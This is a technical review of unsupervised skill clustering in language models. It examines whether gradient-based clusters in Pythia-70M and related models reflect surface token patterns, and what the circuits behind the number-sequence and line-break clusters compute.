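# Surface-level token patterns in the unsupervised skill clusters of language models

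## What is being clustered, and what counts as a surface pattern

Unsupervised skill clustering is a family of methods for identifying a language model's skills without naming them beforehand. An algorithm takes samples of text that the model has processed, compares the model's internal activity on each, and groups similar samples together. People then read each group, called a skill cluster, and try to work out what its members share. The work is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use these methods because a large model has more abilities than anyone could list, and a list that people drew up might divide them in ways that have little to do with how the model works. Many of the clusters found so far concern things as small as closing a bracket or starting a new line.

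### One line of text, token by token

A language model reads text as tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks and white space. Its basic training consists of predicting the next token billions of times. For each prediction, it assigns a probability to every possible token, based on the tokens so far. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of possible tokens as 50,304 for Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes.

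Take a report that wraps its lines at 50 characters and contains this sentence:

```
Rainfall doubled in March (see Table 3) and the
river burst its banks.
```

The line has 47 characters. With a space and "river" it would have 53, so a line break follows "the". A two-letter word would still have fitted. The help that a predictor needs differs a good deal from token to token (the exact split into tokens varies between models):

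| Text so far ends in | Next token | What would help to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | fall | spelling, and the topic of the report |
| Rainfall | doubled | what rainfall can do; many other verbs would fit |
| doubled in | March | the period that the report covers |
| (see | Table | the two tokens just before |
| (see Table | 3 | which tables the report has already cited |
| (see Table 3 | ) | an open bracket a few tokens back, and a reference that looks complete |
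| and the | line break | the usual line width, the characters used so far, and the length of the word to come |

Per-token loss measures how badly the model did on one of these predictions. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With x for the context, y for the next token and w for the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets):

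ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y | x, w)

A model's loss on a token is lower when the model gave that token a higher probability. A closing bracket given a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05, while "doubled" given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens of the Pile, the public text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, especially in larger models, but the average loss came mainly from tokens with much higher losses. The tokens a model predicts well are therefore largely different from the tokens that contribute most to its average loss, and a researcher who studies only the well-predicted ones is studying a particular subset of the text.

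The loss on a sample is a single number, and its gradient has one number for each weight. The gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the model uses certain weights to close brackets, then samples that end in a closing bracket should have gradients that are large on those weights and small elsewhere. For this reason, Michaud and colleagues used similar gradients as a sign of a similar mechanism, though they called the proxy crude.

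Activations are intermediate results, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the model computes at every token position from the text up to that point. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. The activation at "3" in the example would be the same if a comma followed instead of the bracket, but the gradient would change because the loss depends on which token follows. Grouping by gradients therefore uses information about the next token as well as the context, while grouping by activations uses only the context.

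### How samples become clusters

Every clustering starts with a choice of what counts as a sample, and that choice limits what the clustering can find. A sample could be a passage or a document, but in a per-token method it is one token in its context, so the bracket after "Table 3" is one sample and the line break is another. A translation runs over many tokens, so no single sample in a per-token method is a translation. The translation's tokens may land in dozens of different clusters, alongside commas and articles from texts that involve no translation.

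The researcher then describes each sample by a vector, such as its gradient, an activation, or its losses at successive points in training, and chooses a measure of similarity. A common one is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine ignores length, so two samples whose gradients point the same way count as identical even if one gradient is much larger.

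An algorithm then forms the clusters. Michaud and colleagues asked for 400 clusters in the set from which they show examples, while noting that the right number is unclear in advance. Gordon and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for sets of samples with many links inside the set and few to samples outside it. This produced 510 clusters and left other tokens unclustered. A person or a language model then labels each cluster by reading snippets of text. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the 510 clusters, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the labels by hand. A label like "newline after closing brace" describes what the snippets have in common, but the computation behind them may or may not fit that description.

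None of these choices has a neutral default. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster because they cluster for different purposes, and that the same objects can usually be divided into real categories in many ways. He gives the example of biological species, some of which vary so much in size and range that an algorithm that penalises large distances within a group will split them, even if it works well elsewhere. von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, likewise argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing what the user wants it for.

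Hennig also separates realist aims, where the researcher hopes to discover a real structure, from constructive ones, where any convenient division will do. Sorting tokens in order to browse a model's behaviour is constructive. The claim that the clusters are the model's skills is realist, so it needs evidence from outside the clustering.

### The usual procedure: name the task first

Most research on the inner workings of language models starts with a chosen behaviour instead of using clustering to find one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach in three steps. First, researchers pick a behaviour, write a set of prompts that brings it out, and choose a score for how well the model does. Second, they decide how finely to divide the model into components. Third, they overwrite the activations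 of one component after another, often with activations from a different prompt, and see whether the score changes. The components that affect the score, and the connections between them, form the circuit for that behaviour.

A standard case is comparing years. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with 18 or a higher number. When Conmy and colleagues automated the search for the connections in the model that produce this behavior, their program kept 68 of about 32,000, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Another much-studied case is identifying the indirect object. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary".

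These units of behaviour are tasks that people name and define in advance, so everyone knows what the circuit is supposed to explain. But the procedure returns one circuit per task whether or not the model uses a single mechanism for it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They scored circuits by faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 when it does no better than a baseline with the circuit knocked out. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task. A single circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and a researcher could not have told from those scores that it combined two mechanisms.

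Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of single tasks. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. Some of these failures may come from how the method selects connections, and one-way transfer is compatible with a partly shared mechanism. Still, the result weakens the case for judging clusters against human-named tasks. If "finding the indirect object" does not correspond to one mechanism, a set of clusters without it is not obviously missing anything. Rai and colleagues respond by adding a clustering step within each task before searching for circuits.

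### Three senses of "surface-level"

People who look through skill clusters often call them shallow or superficial, and the word covers three separate claims.

Calling a cluster a surface pattern can mean three different things. The first is that every member has the same next token, such as a closing bracket or a line break, which makes it a single-token cluster. The second is that the cluster's label describes a surface-level pattern, meaning a regularity that can be stated in terms of token identity, position, punctuation or format, without mentioning meaning or purpose. The third is that the model gets the prediction right from nearby cues, such as the two or three tokens just before.

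One of these does not imply the next. A cluster of fifty sentences in which Mary receives something would be a single-token cluster, with "Mary" as the next token throughout, but its natural label would describe who gave what to whom. Line breaks and closing brackets show the more important differences, because their labels really do describe format.

Gordon and colleagues list one cluster of line breaks after a closing brace in computer code and another of line breaks in legal text wrapped at a fixed width. Both clusters have the same next token and a label about layout. The closing brace is a strong cue and might be enough to predict the line break in code, but the preceding token cannot be enough in wrapped text, as the rainfall example shows. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, handles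 such text. The model counts the characters in the current line, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the word it is about to produce fits in the space left.

Predicting a line break can require knowledge of chemistry, as one pair of their prompts shows. The text has lines of at most 50 characters, and the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum", which does not fit, so a line break is correct. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so there is no break. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the activations that carries the character count, the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break, so the model uses the count to predict line breaks.

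They also note that line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the 400 gradient clusters in Pythia-70M. Pythia-70M is far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and may use a rougher method. But Gurnee and colleagues report that even tiny models can do the task given enough context, and no method that uses only the last few tokens could do it reliably.

Closing brackets are a different case because the number needed varies. The seven models studied in *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) represent one, two, three and four closing parentheses as four separate tokens, so a cluster for "close whatever is open" would contain several next tokens. Its label would still be about punctuation, but the prediction can be hard. Every model got one and two parentheses right, while the GPT-2 models scored zero on four. The most reliable component in the study was an attention head (a unit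 that fetches information from earlier positions) in CodeLlama-7b. It was nearly perfect on all four cases, compared with 96% for the whole model, and drew mainly on the name of the first function in the statement. Many other components promoted closing parentheses largely regardless of how many were needed, so even this small skill is spread over components that vary widely in reliability.

The cue may be only a few tokens back, like the open bracket in "(see Table 3", or hundreds of tokens back, as it can be in a nested list. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code with nearly all weights set to zero, which makes circuits small enough to read in full. To decide between one closing square bracket and two, their model averages a signal for open brackets over the entire context and closes both lists if the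 average is high enough. This fails on long lists because the extra tokens dilute the average. Ordinary models of similar ability also fail on long lists, which suggests that they do something comparable. The computation uses the whole context but only counts a punctuation mark, so a pattern that depends on distant tokens can still be a surface pattern.

The recurring finding is that most clusters from per-token methods have labels about token identity, punctuation or format, and many are single-token clusters. Few of the clusters from these methods match a task named in advance.

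Whether the clusters reflect shallow computations can't be determined from their labels. Michaud and colleagues observed that most of their clusters involved predicting the same token, but usually for a coherent reason. The larger question is whether the surface patterns come from the model, the text or the method. They could come from the model, if the parts that do the predicting are organised around features such as brackets and line breaks. They could come from the text, since the Pile is full of code, citations and markup whose next token is nearly certain, and any summary of predictable tokens would be full of them too. Or they could come from the method, because a procedure whose samples are single tokens will tend to find what single tokens have in common. Each explanation implies different results when researchers switch off components, replace the trained network with an untrained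 one, or cluster whole documents.

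## Clustering gradients in a small Pythia model

Clustering tokens by their gradients began as a test of a theory about scale. As developers train larger models on more text, average loss falls smoothly along a power law, but particular abilities often appear abruptly. Under the power law, the amount by which loss exceeds some floor is proportional to the number of weights raised to a small negative power. To explain both observations, Michaud and colleagues hypothesized that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, which they called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum could be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill.

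Some quanta help with far more predictions than others. Suppose that the k-th most useful one helps on a fraction p_k of all tokens, with

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

and that models learn the quanta in that order. A model that has learned the first n of them still pays an extra loss on every token that needs a later one. The sum of p_k over all k above n is roughly proportional to n^−α. If a model's room for quanta grows in proportion to N, its loss above the floor falls as N^−α, and the smooth curve is an average over a great many small jumps.

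Michaud and colleagues measured this exponent on six Pythia models and got 0.083. The theory then predicts that the frequencies of the quanta fall off with an exponent of 1.083. Checking this prediction requires a list of the quanta in ordinary language, which nobody had, so they devised a method to produce one, called quanta discovery from gradients (QDG).

They considered two simpler ways of sorting tokens. They could group samples by the next token, but the same token can follow for different reasons. They could also group them by the last few tokens of the context, but a prediction often depends on the whole text. They concluded that they probably couldn't find the quanta from inputs or outputs, and that they needed information from inside the model.

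### From one token to one of 400 groups

They used Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million weights. Some 51 million of these sit in two large matrices at its ends: the embedding, which turns each token into a vector, and the unembedding, which turns the last layer's vector into a score for every possible token. The other 19 million lie in between, nearly all of them in attention layers, which carry information from one position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the vector at each position on its own. QDG has six steps:

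1. Run the model on a context from the Pile's test set and compute the loss on one next token. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, then gives one number for each weight.
2. Keep the numbers for the attention and MLP weights, and string them together into a single vector of about 19 million entries.
3. Divide the vector by its length, so that every sample has a vector of length 1.
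4. Compute the cosine C between the vectors of every pair of samples. With 10,000 samples there are about 50 million pairs.
5. Convert each cosine into an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(C)/π, which runs from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.
6. Apply spectral clustering with the number of clusters set to 400. The algorithm treats the samples as points joined by links, with the similarities as the strengths of the links. From the eigenvectors of a matrix built out of those links, it gives each sample a short list of coordinates, so that samples with strong mutual links land close together. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then places 400 centres among the points and assigns each sample to the nearest.

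An average cluster therefore holds 25 samples. Two samples whose gradients are at right angles, and so have nothing in common by this measure, still get an angular similarity of 0.5, half the maximum. The algorithm has to find groups among samples that are all fairly strongly linked to each other.

Storing 10,000 gradients of 19 million numbers each would take about 760 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and computing the similarities took a few hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics chip. Because of these demands, Michaud and colleagues applied QDG only to the smallest Pythia model and ran the computation only a handful of times. The best-known set of skill clusters therefore comes from a model that was weak even in 2023.

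Michaud and colleagues left out the embedding and unembedding weights to save computation, and because they suspected that the gradients of those weights would reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation between them. They also left out the weights of the layer norms, small components that rescale activations, because in toy experiments those gradients seemed to carry less information about the clusters.

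### What the filters kept out

Michaud and colleagues included a token in the 10,000 samples only if the model's loss on it was below 0.1 nats, which means the model gave the correct token a probability above e^−0.1, or about 90.5 per cent. They excluded poorly predicted tokens because the model may have no mechanism for predicting them, which would leave nothing to cluster by. They also had an intuition that well-predicted tokens were more likely to depend on a single quantum.

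The reasoning is partly sound, but the filter selects for predictable text as well as skill in the model. So many other verbs would fit in "Rainfall doubled in March" that no amount of knowledge about weather could raise the probability of "doubled" above 0.9. A closing bracket or the second half of a split word can pass the threshold easily. Tasks that people name tend to involve choices among many plausible words, as with the verb in the rainfall example. A translator usually has several good ways to begin a sentence, so the opening of a translation would seldom enter the sample, while the punctuation at its end might.

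The filter also excludes the tokens that contribute most to the average loss. In Michaud and colleagues' measurements, these tokens have losses of 5 to 10 bits, or probabilities of roughly 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,000. A skill that raised such a token's probability from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20 would be very useful, but QDG could not detect it from that token.

A separate filter targeted tokens that a model could predict by copying from earlier text, which researchers call induction. If the text says "the river Severn burst" and later "the river Severn", a model can predict "burst" by finding the earlier passage and repeating what came next. Michaud and colleagues dropped every token that completed a three-token sequence already present in the context, and admitted that the rule was not very comprehensive. Induction tokens were common enough to crowd out other skills, and in early experiments QDG had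 trouble putting them in the same cluster.

That trouble deserves more attention than a line about filtering suggests. In the interview *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaël Trazzi asked Michaud what it means for a network's abilities to be discrete, and Michaud gave induction as his example. Induction appears fairly suddenly in training and works on sequences that are new to the model. If any skill should count as a quantum, induction should, but QDG did not group its instances together.

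### What the groups contained

Michaud and colleagues judged by inspection that most clusters had a coherent reason for their shared next token. They did not score coherence or use a second group of readers.

Michaud and colleagues chose two clusters for their opening illustration. In one, the model continues a numerical sequence that goes up step by step, and the next token is a different number in different samples. In the other, it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In his interview with Trazzi, Michaud described much plainer clusters, such as "t" following "don'" and a comma following "however". He counted these as quanta too, since knowing that a comma often follows "however" helps with many predictions on internet text.

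Michaud and colleagues repeated the exercise on TinyStories-33M, a small model whose training text consists of simple children's stories. They again made 400 clusters from 10,000 tokens, but with a looser threshold of 1 bit, which admits any token with a probability above 0.5. Many clusters matched a stock phrase or habit of the stories. The published examples from both models look like this:

| Model | What the samples share | Next token |
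|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | a numerical sequence continues | various numbers |
| Pythia-70M | a line of wrapped text is full | line break |
| Pythia-70M | the context ends in "don'" | t |
| Pythia-70M | the context ends in "however" | comma |
| TinyStories-33M | the context ends in "Once upon a" | time |
| TinyStories-33M | a phrase of time such as "One day" or "Soon" | comma |
| TinyStories-33M | a character is about to speak | opening quotation mark |
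| TinyStories-33M | the story returns to something mentioned earlier | various nouns |

Six of the eight are single-token clusters. The noun cluster comes closest to a task a person might name. In one sample, a girl asks to touch a sunflower and later rides her bike past it, and the model predicts the first piece of "sunflower" at that second mention. In others, a boy puts his wagon somewhere, or children thank their mother for a letter. The model has to predict which thing in the story will be mentioned again. This is harder than repeating a fixed phrase, though the model could get many of these right by favouring any noun that has already occurred.

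TinyStories uses a small vocabulary and repeats its plots, so the abundance of stock phrases there is unsurprising. "Once upon a" opens many of the documents, and almost any clustering method would produce a cluster for it. The looser threshold may have helped the noun cluster to form, since a model rarely assigns 90 per cent probability to any one object that a sentence might mention. Michaud and colleagues did not test both thresholds on the same model, so the effect of the threshold is a guess.

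### A check with a known answer

Real text has no known correct clustering, so Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on an artificial problem whose parts they had designed, called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, of which exactly one is on, and it determines which three of the remaining 100 bits matter. The network must predict whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. Since every control bit has its own set of three, the problem contains 500 separate subtasks, and a network can learn some of them without learning the rest.

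They made some subtasks much more common than others, with frequencies following a power law with exponent 1.4. Then they trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, collected 10,000 samples on which it had almost no loss, and clustered their gradients. Samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients, on average, than samples from different subtasks. But on a log-log plot of cluster size against rank, the slope was about −1.1, when it should have been −1.4.

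With a slope of −1.4, the group ranked hundredth should be 25 times smaller than the group ranked tenth, but with −1.1 it is only 13 times smaller. A clustering algorithm could produce this error by splitting the big subtasks and merging the small ones. Both would be easy to do in a sample with the intended frequencies, where the most common subtask would supply about a third of the 10,000 items and the hundredth only five or six.

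They also built a simpler simulation to test how reliable such estimates are. It had 1,000 subtasks, and each sample's "gradient" was a random vector for its subtask plus random noise. They varied the amount of noise and the number of dimensions, and best matched the shape of Pythia's curves with 1,000 dimensions and noise with twice the spread of the signal. In that setting, two samples from the same subtask have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. If the similar curves reflect similar structure, the clusters in the language model are faint, and many boundaries between them could easily have fallen elsewhere. Estimating the exponent from such data gave errors of around 0.2.

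For Pythia itself, they measured a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. They repeated the clustering with different numbers of clusters and measured the slope of the outer edge of all the curves between ranks 100 and 1,000. The gap of 0.16 is within their margin of 0.2, and they called the agreement tentative.

It deserves even less weight than that, because the error in the parity problem was 0.3, larger than the margin, and made the slope too shallow. If QDG flattened the curve for Pythia by as much, the true slope would be about −1.5, well away from the prediction. Zipf's law could also explain any slope near −1. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow this power law, which has an exponent close to 1, so a method that sorted samples purely by their next token could produce a similar curve without having found any skills.

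### Why the next token stays in the gradient

QDG leaves out the unembedding matrix, which carries the most direct trace of the next token. This was meant to make the method less dependent on outputs, but the gradients of all the other weights still carry a trace of that token. The calculation that shows this was done for this report from the standard formulas; Michaud and colleagues do not give it.

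The scores that the model assigns to the possible tokens are called logits. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p. If the token that actually came next is y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is

∂ℓ/∂z = p − e_y

where e_y is the one-hot target, a vector with a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other. Suppose the model gave a closing bracket a probability of 0.95. The bracket's entry in p − e_y is then −0.05, and the entries of all the other tokens add up to +0.05. This vector is the error signal. Backpropagation passes it down through the network, transforming it at each layer, and computes the gradient of every weight from it. Leaving out the gradients of the unembedding matrix does nothing to stop the signal from reaching the attention and MLP layers.

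Now take a single linear layer at a single token position. Call its input a, and the error signal that arrives at its output d. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is d_i × a_j, so the layer's whole gradient is the matrix G = d aᵀ. For two samples, the cosine between their gradients is a product:

cos(G₁, G₂) = cos(d₁, d₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

The similarity of the gradients is the similarity of the error signals times the similarity of the inputs. If either is close to zero, so is the result.

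The next token's effect on the error signals is easiest to work out at the logits. Suppose two samples have the same next token, and in each the model gave all of the remaining probability ε to one other token, a different one in each sample. Each error signal is then −ε at the next token and +ε at the other token, so its squared length is 2ε². The two vectors overlap only at the next token, so their dot product is ε² and their cosine is 0.5. This cosine doesn't depend on ε, so it is the same whether the model gave the next token a probability of 91 or 99.9 per cent.

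If each sample instead has ten equally likely runners-up, and the two lists have no token in common, each runner-up has an entry of only ε/10. The squared length falls to 1.1ε² and the cosine rises to about 0.91. Repeating the sum for other combinations gives the following, provided that neither target is among the other sample's runners-up:

| Next tokens | Runners-up | Cosine with one runner-up each | Cosine with ten each |
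|---|---|---|---|
| same | all different | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| different | all the same | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| different | all different | 0 | 0 |

The table follows from a general rule. The target's entry is equal in magnitude to the sum of all the other entries, so it makes up at least half of the squared length. Two samples therefore have a cosine of at least 0.5 at the logits if they have the same next token, however little their contexts have in common, and at most 0.5 if they have different ones. This means the samples are already separated by next token before the signal enters any layer.

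The layers blur this separation. The signal that leaves the unembedding is Wᵀ(p − e_y), where W is the unembedding matrix, and it has far fewer entries than there are possible tokens. If two tokens have similar rows in W, their error signals will be similar. This may be true of numbers, which would help explain how samples that continue with different numbers could share a cluster. A full gradient also sums contributions from many layers and from all the earlier positions that influenced the prediction, so the cosine between two gradients is a weighted mixture of many products like the one above. The tendency towards single-token clusters carries over to Pythia, but the exact figures in the table do not.

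The same formula may explain the trouble with induction. The operation is always the same, but the copied token can be anything, such as a surname in one sample and a variable name in the next. The error signals therefore have little in common for most pairs of samples, and the product is small even if the same attention heads copied the token in both. This measure is worst at finding skills that are defined by what they do and whose outputs vary freely. Many human-named tasks are of this kind, including translation, arithmetic and finding the indirect object.

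The same product also bears on the defence that clusters share a reason as well as a token. Its second factor compares the inputs to a layer, which reflect the context. A line break in computer code and one in wrapped prose have similar error signals, but the network represents their contexts differently, so they can easily end up in separate clusters. A reader would then find a coherent reason for the line breaks in each cluster. This would happen if the model had separate mechanisms for code and prose, but it could also happen if a single set of weights handled both, because the inputs to those weights would still differ. The arithmetic of gradients predicts coherent clusters in either case, so finding them doesn't settle whether the model has a separate mechanism for each.

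### One quantum per token

QDG puts each sample into exactly one cluster, so reading the clusters as quanta assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if several quanta contribute. The derivation of their scaling law assumes that every token is monogenic, and they designed the parity problem to meet the same assumption.

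Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of this in real text by following the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss stays high and then drops almost to zero at one particular size, as expected if the larger model has just acquired the one quantum needed to predict the token. On most tokens the loss improves at several sizes, so most tokens must be polygenic if their hypothesis is right. In the interview with Trazzi, Michaud said that the sharp drops seemed to involve facts more often, whereas the gradual curves might come from many heuristics working together. This division assumes that a larger model contains the quanta of a smaller one, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that large and small networks might have very little in common.

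The low-loss filter was partly meant to deal with the problem, on the intuition that confident predictions are more often monogenic. But a model can also be confident because several mechanisms promote the same token. In the models that Rai, Moran and colleagues studied, many separate components promote closing parentheses, so a prediction of one could have a very low loss and still be polygenic.

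A small example shows how QDG handles such tokens. Suppose that each quantum contributes a gradient of equal length, at right angles to all the others. Sample A uses quanta 1 and 2, sample B uses 2 and 3, and sample C uses 3 and 4. The cosine similarity is 0.5 between A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C. Because QDG assigns each sample to only one cluster, it must either separate B from a sample it resembles or put A and C together even though they are unrelated.

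Gradients are also limited as evidence of mechanism because they measure how a small change to the weights would affect the loss, not which parts of the model produced the prediction. An attention head that already attends fully to the open bracket may hardly respond to a small change in its weights, so it would contribute little to the gradient even if removing it would ruin the prediction. Dividing each gradient vector by its length makes this worse for very confident tokens, because it scales up their small remaining sensitivity to count as much as any other sample's.

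Michaud acknowledged most of this early on. In the interview with Trazzi, he called some of the clusters junk and explained that the algorithm must assign every sample to a cluster, so some low-quality clusters are bound to appear. He thought perhaps 200 of the 400 clusters might be useful as a list of behaviours for which researchers could look for circuits. He also pointed out that the clustering itself enforces the discreteness that the theory is about, and wondered whether this was the right way to think about networks at all.

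In January 2026 he went further, describing the published examples in an essay on his website as cherry-picked, and most of the other clusters as either simpler or incoherent. The simpler clusters, presumably ones like the comma after "however", strengthen the impression that QDG mostly returns surface patterns. They also suggest that the line breaks and number sequences in the opening illustration made the method seem to find deeper patterns than it usually did. The incoherent clusters have no shared surface pattern. They contain samples that the algorithm had to put somewhere, and they provide no evidence of how the model organises its skills.

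## What two discovered clusters turn out to compute

Michaud and colleagues began with two clusters, one of continued number sequences and one of line breaks in wrapped text. Other researchers have since studied how models perform both skills. One group ran new clusterings on Pythia-70M and searched for the components behind each cluster. Gurnee and colleagues instead traced line breaking, as a known behaviour, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They did no clustering, but they give the fullest account of how much computation a skill labelled as formatting can involve.

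### A circuit for every cluster

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), including Michaud, aimed to start from raw text and explain behaviours that nobody had named beforehand. To represent each sample as a vector, they tried activations, estimates of how much each component contributed to the prediction, and gradients. They used spectral clustering on 8,192 samples for the first two. For gradients, they increased the number of samples to 100,000, ten times as many as Michaud and colleagues had used, so they had to compress each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection and use the simpler k-means algorithm.

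They kept a token only if its loss was below 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment. To exclude copying, they also dropped any token that had followed the same preceding token earlier in the context.

Marks and colleagues then computed a circuit for each cluster. Its parts are features from sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, which is rarely true of a single neuron. The autoencoders failed to account for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the circuits include these errors as unlabelled parts.

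To measure how much a feature matters, they compared the loss with the feature set to zero against the normal loss:

effect of feature a = ℓ(x, y with a set to 0) − ℓ(x, y)

A positive effect means the feature helps the model predict the token. Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so the researchers estimated each effect from the slope of the loss at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. They added up each feature's effects over all positions in a context, averaged the totals over the cluster, and kept the features whose average was above a threshold, which was 0.4 for the number-sequence cluster. A loss increase of that size would lower the correct token's probability from 0.95 to about 0.64.

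This procedure returns a circuit for any set of tokens, even an incoherent one. Because it averages over the cluster, a feature that matters a great deal to half of the tokens and not at all to the rest can still pass the threshold. A cluster's circuit is therefore a list of features that are useful for at least some of its tokens, and someone has to read the list to find out whether the features belong to one mechanism.

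Marks and colleagues called evaluating such clusters and circuits an important open problem. They presented the cluster circuits as annotated diagrams but did not score how much of the behaviour each one reproduces. Their result on a task they had defined by hand suggests that such scores matter. The task was to make a verb agree with a distant subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They found a circuit of 86 parts, small enough to annotate, but its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb.

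### From 3 to 4

Suppose a text contains "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3", each followed by a few paragraphs, and then "Chapter" once more. Pythia-70M's circuit for such cases, which Marks and colleagues found for their cluster 382, runs through the model's six layers roughly as follows:

1. Early features respond to particular number tokens, such as "3".
2. Later features respond to the same number in other notations, including "iii" and "Three".
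3. Narrow induction features detect that the current token, "Chapter", also came just before the earlier "3", and bring forward information from that "3".
4. Succession features in the attention of layer 3 (the fourth layer, since the count starts at 0) promote whatever comes next in an ordered series, for many different numbers and letters.
5. A feature in the last layer combines these signals and promotes "4" in lists where the same string precedes every item.

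Copying alone would give "3", and succession alone would not determine which number to continue from. The filter had removed tokens that the model could copy, but "Chapter 4" passed because that pair had not occurred before. Induction still appeared, as a step in a different skill. If many skills use induction as a step, its traces will be spread over many clusters, which may be part of why Michaud and colleagues had trouble getting induction tokens into one cluster.

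Researchers already knew about succession from work on whole attention heads. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports that numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23, share a feature, and shows that a head that adds one depends on these features. A memorised list of pairs would not require shared features. Marks and colleagues found succession without writing prompts to elicit it, which is a success for the unsupervised approach.

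In their diagram, however, the succession feature in layer 3 had no inputs. Mueller (2024), who had helped produce the circuit, explains why in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. The method keeps a feature only if removing it noticeably changes the final prediction, but an effect can depend on a cause, and that cause on an earlier one, without the effect depending on the earlier one. He gives an example from Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

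Mueller therefore recomputed the circuit with the succession feature's own activation as the target, and this time he found its inputs. Features in the first layer detect specific numbers, features in the second detect runs of numbers in any order, and features in the third detect runs that increase. A parallel chain of features detects commas in general, then commas inside lists of numbers. He concluded that the feature does handle succession, but mainly for numbers, which is narrower than the first reading.

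His account also suggests that the cluster may be narrower than a general ability to count upwards. He describes its behaviour as predicting "4" in a list that has reached 3, and the strongest feature in the last layer of the original circuit turns "3" into "4" specifically. If most of its members have "4" as their next token, it is close to being a single-token cluster. Michaud and colleagues' number cluster, from a separate clustering of the same model, did contain various next tokens.

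The new circuit also included features that activate inside citations of the form "[@12]". Many texts in the cluster contain such citations, and Mueller suspected that these features reflect how the model handles those texts, not how it continues a sequence. The model does use the features, but they are in the circuit because the cluster happened to include those texts.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) later found something similar in a larger model. They sorted about 18,000 confident predictions into 500 groups by their activations and picked a few groups that looked interesting. For every prompt in a chosen group, they computed a circuit of 200 features and condensed it into ten parts. They then looked for features that repeatedly ended up in the same part.

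For incrementing sequences, they reported two such sets. One detects an opening bracket, and the other consists of induction features, including one that activates on "03" when the earlier text contained "02". That feature is in layer 18, which fits Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in the study, but rules out Pythia-70M, which has only six layers. Cao and colleagues therefore found new circuits for a similar behaviour rather than splitting cluster 382 itself. The induction features are better evidence because they recur in a different model. The bracket features look more like Mueller's citations. They would be useful wherever a text numbers its items as (1), (2) and (3), and they have little to do with adding one. The other two behaviours that Cao and colleagues illustrate, closing an HTML tag and continuing after an apostrophe, are both surface patterns.

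### Two routes to the word "to"

Marks and colleagues' other annotated example, cluster 475, consists of contexts in which the next token is "to" before a verb. This looks like a single-token cluster of the plainest kind, but the prediction depends on grammar. The model first detects verbs that often take an infinitive, such as "remember" and "require". It then uses two separate mechanisms:

- One detects a verb, participle or adjective that an infinitive can follow directly, as in "They were excited to".
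- The other detects an object that can stand between the verb and the infinitive, as in "They asked us to".

Both raise the probability of "to" in the last layer, and they never fully merge on the way there.

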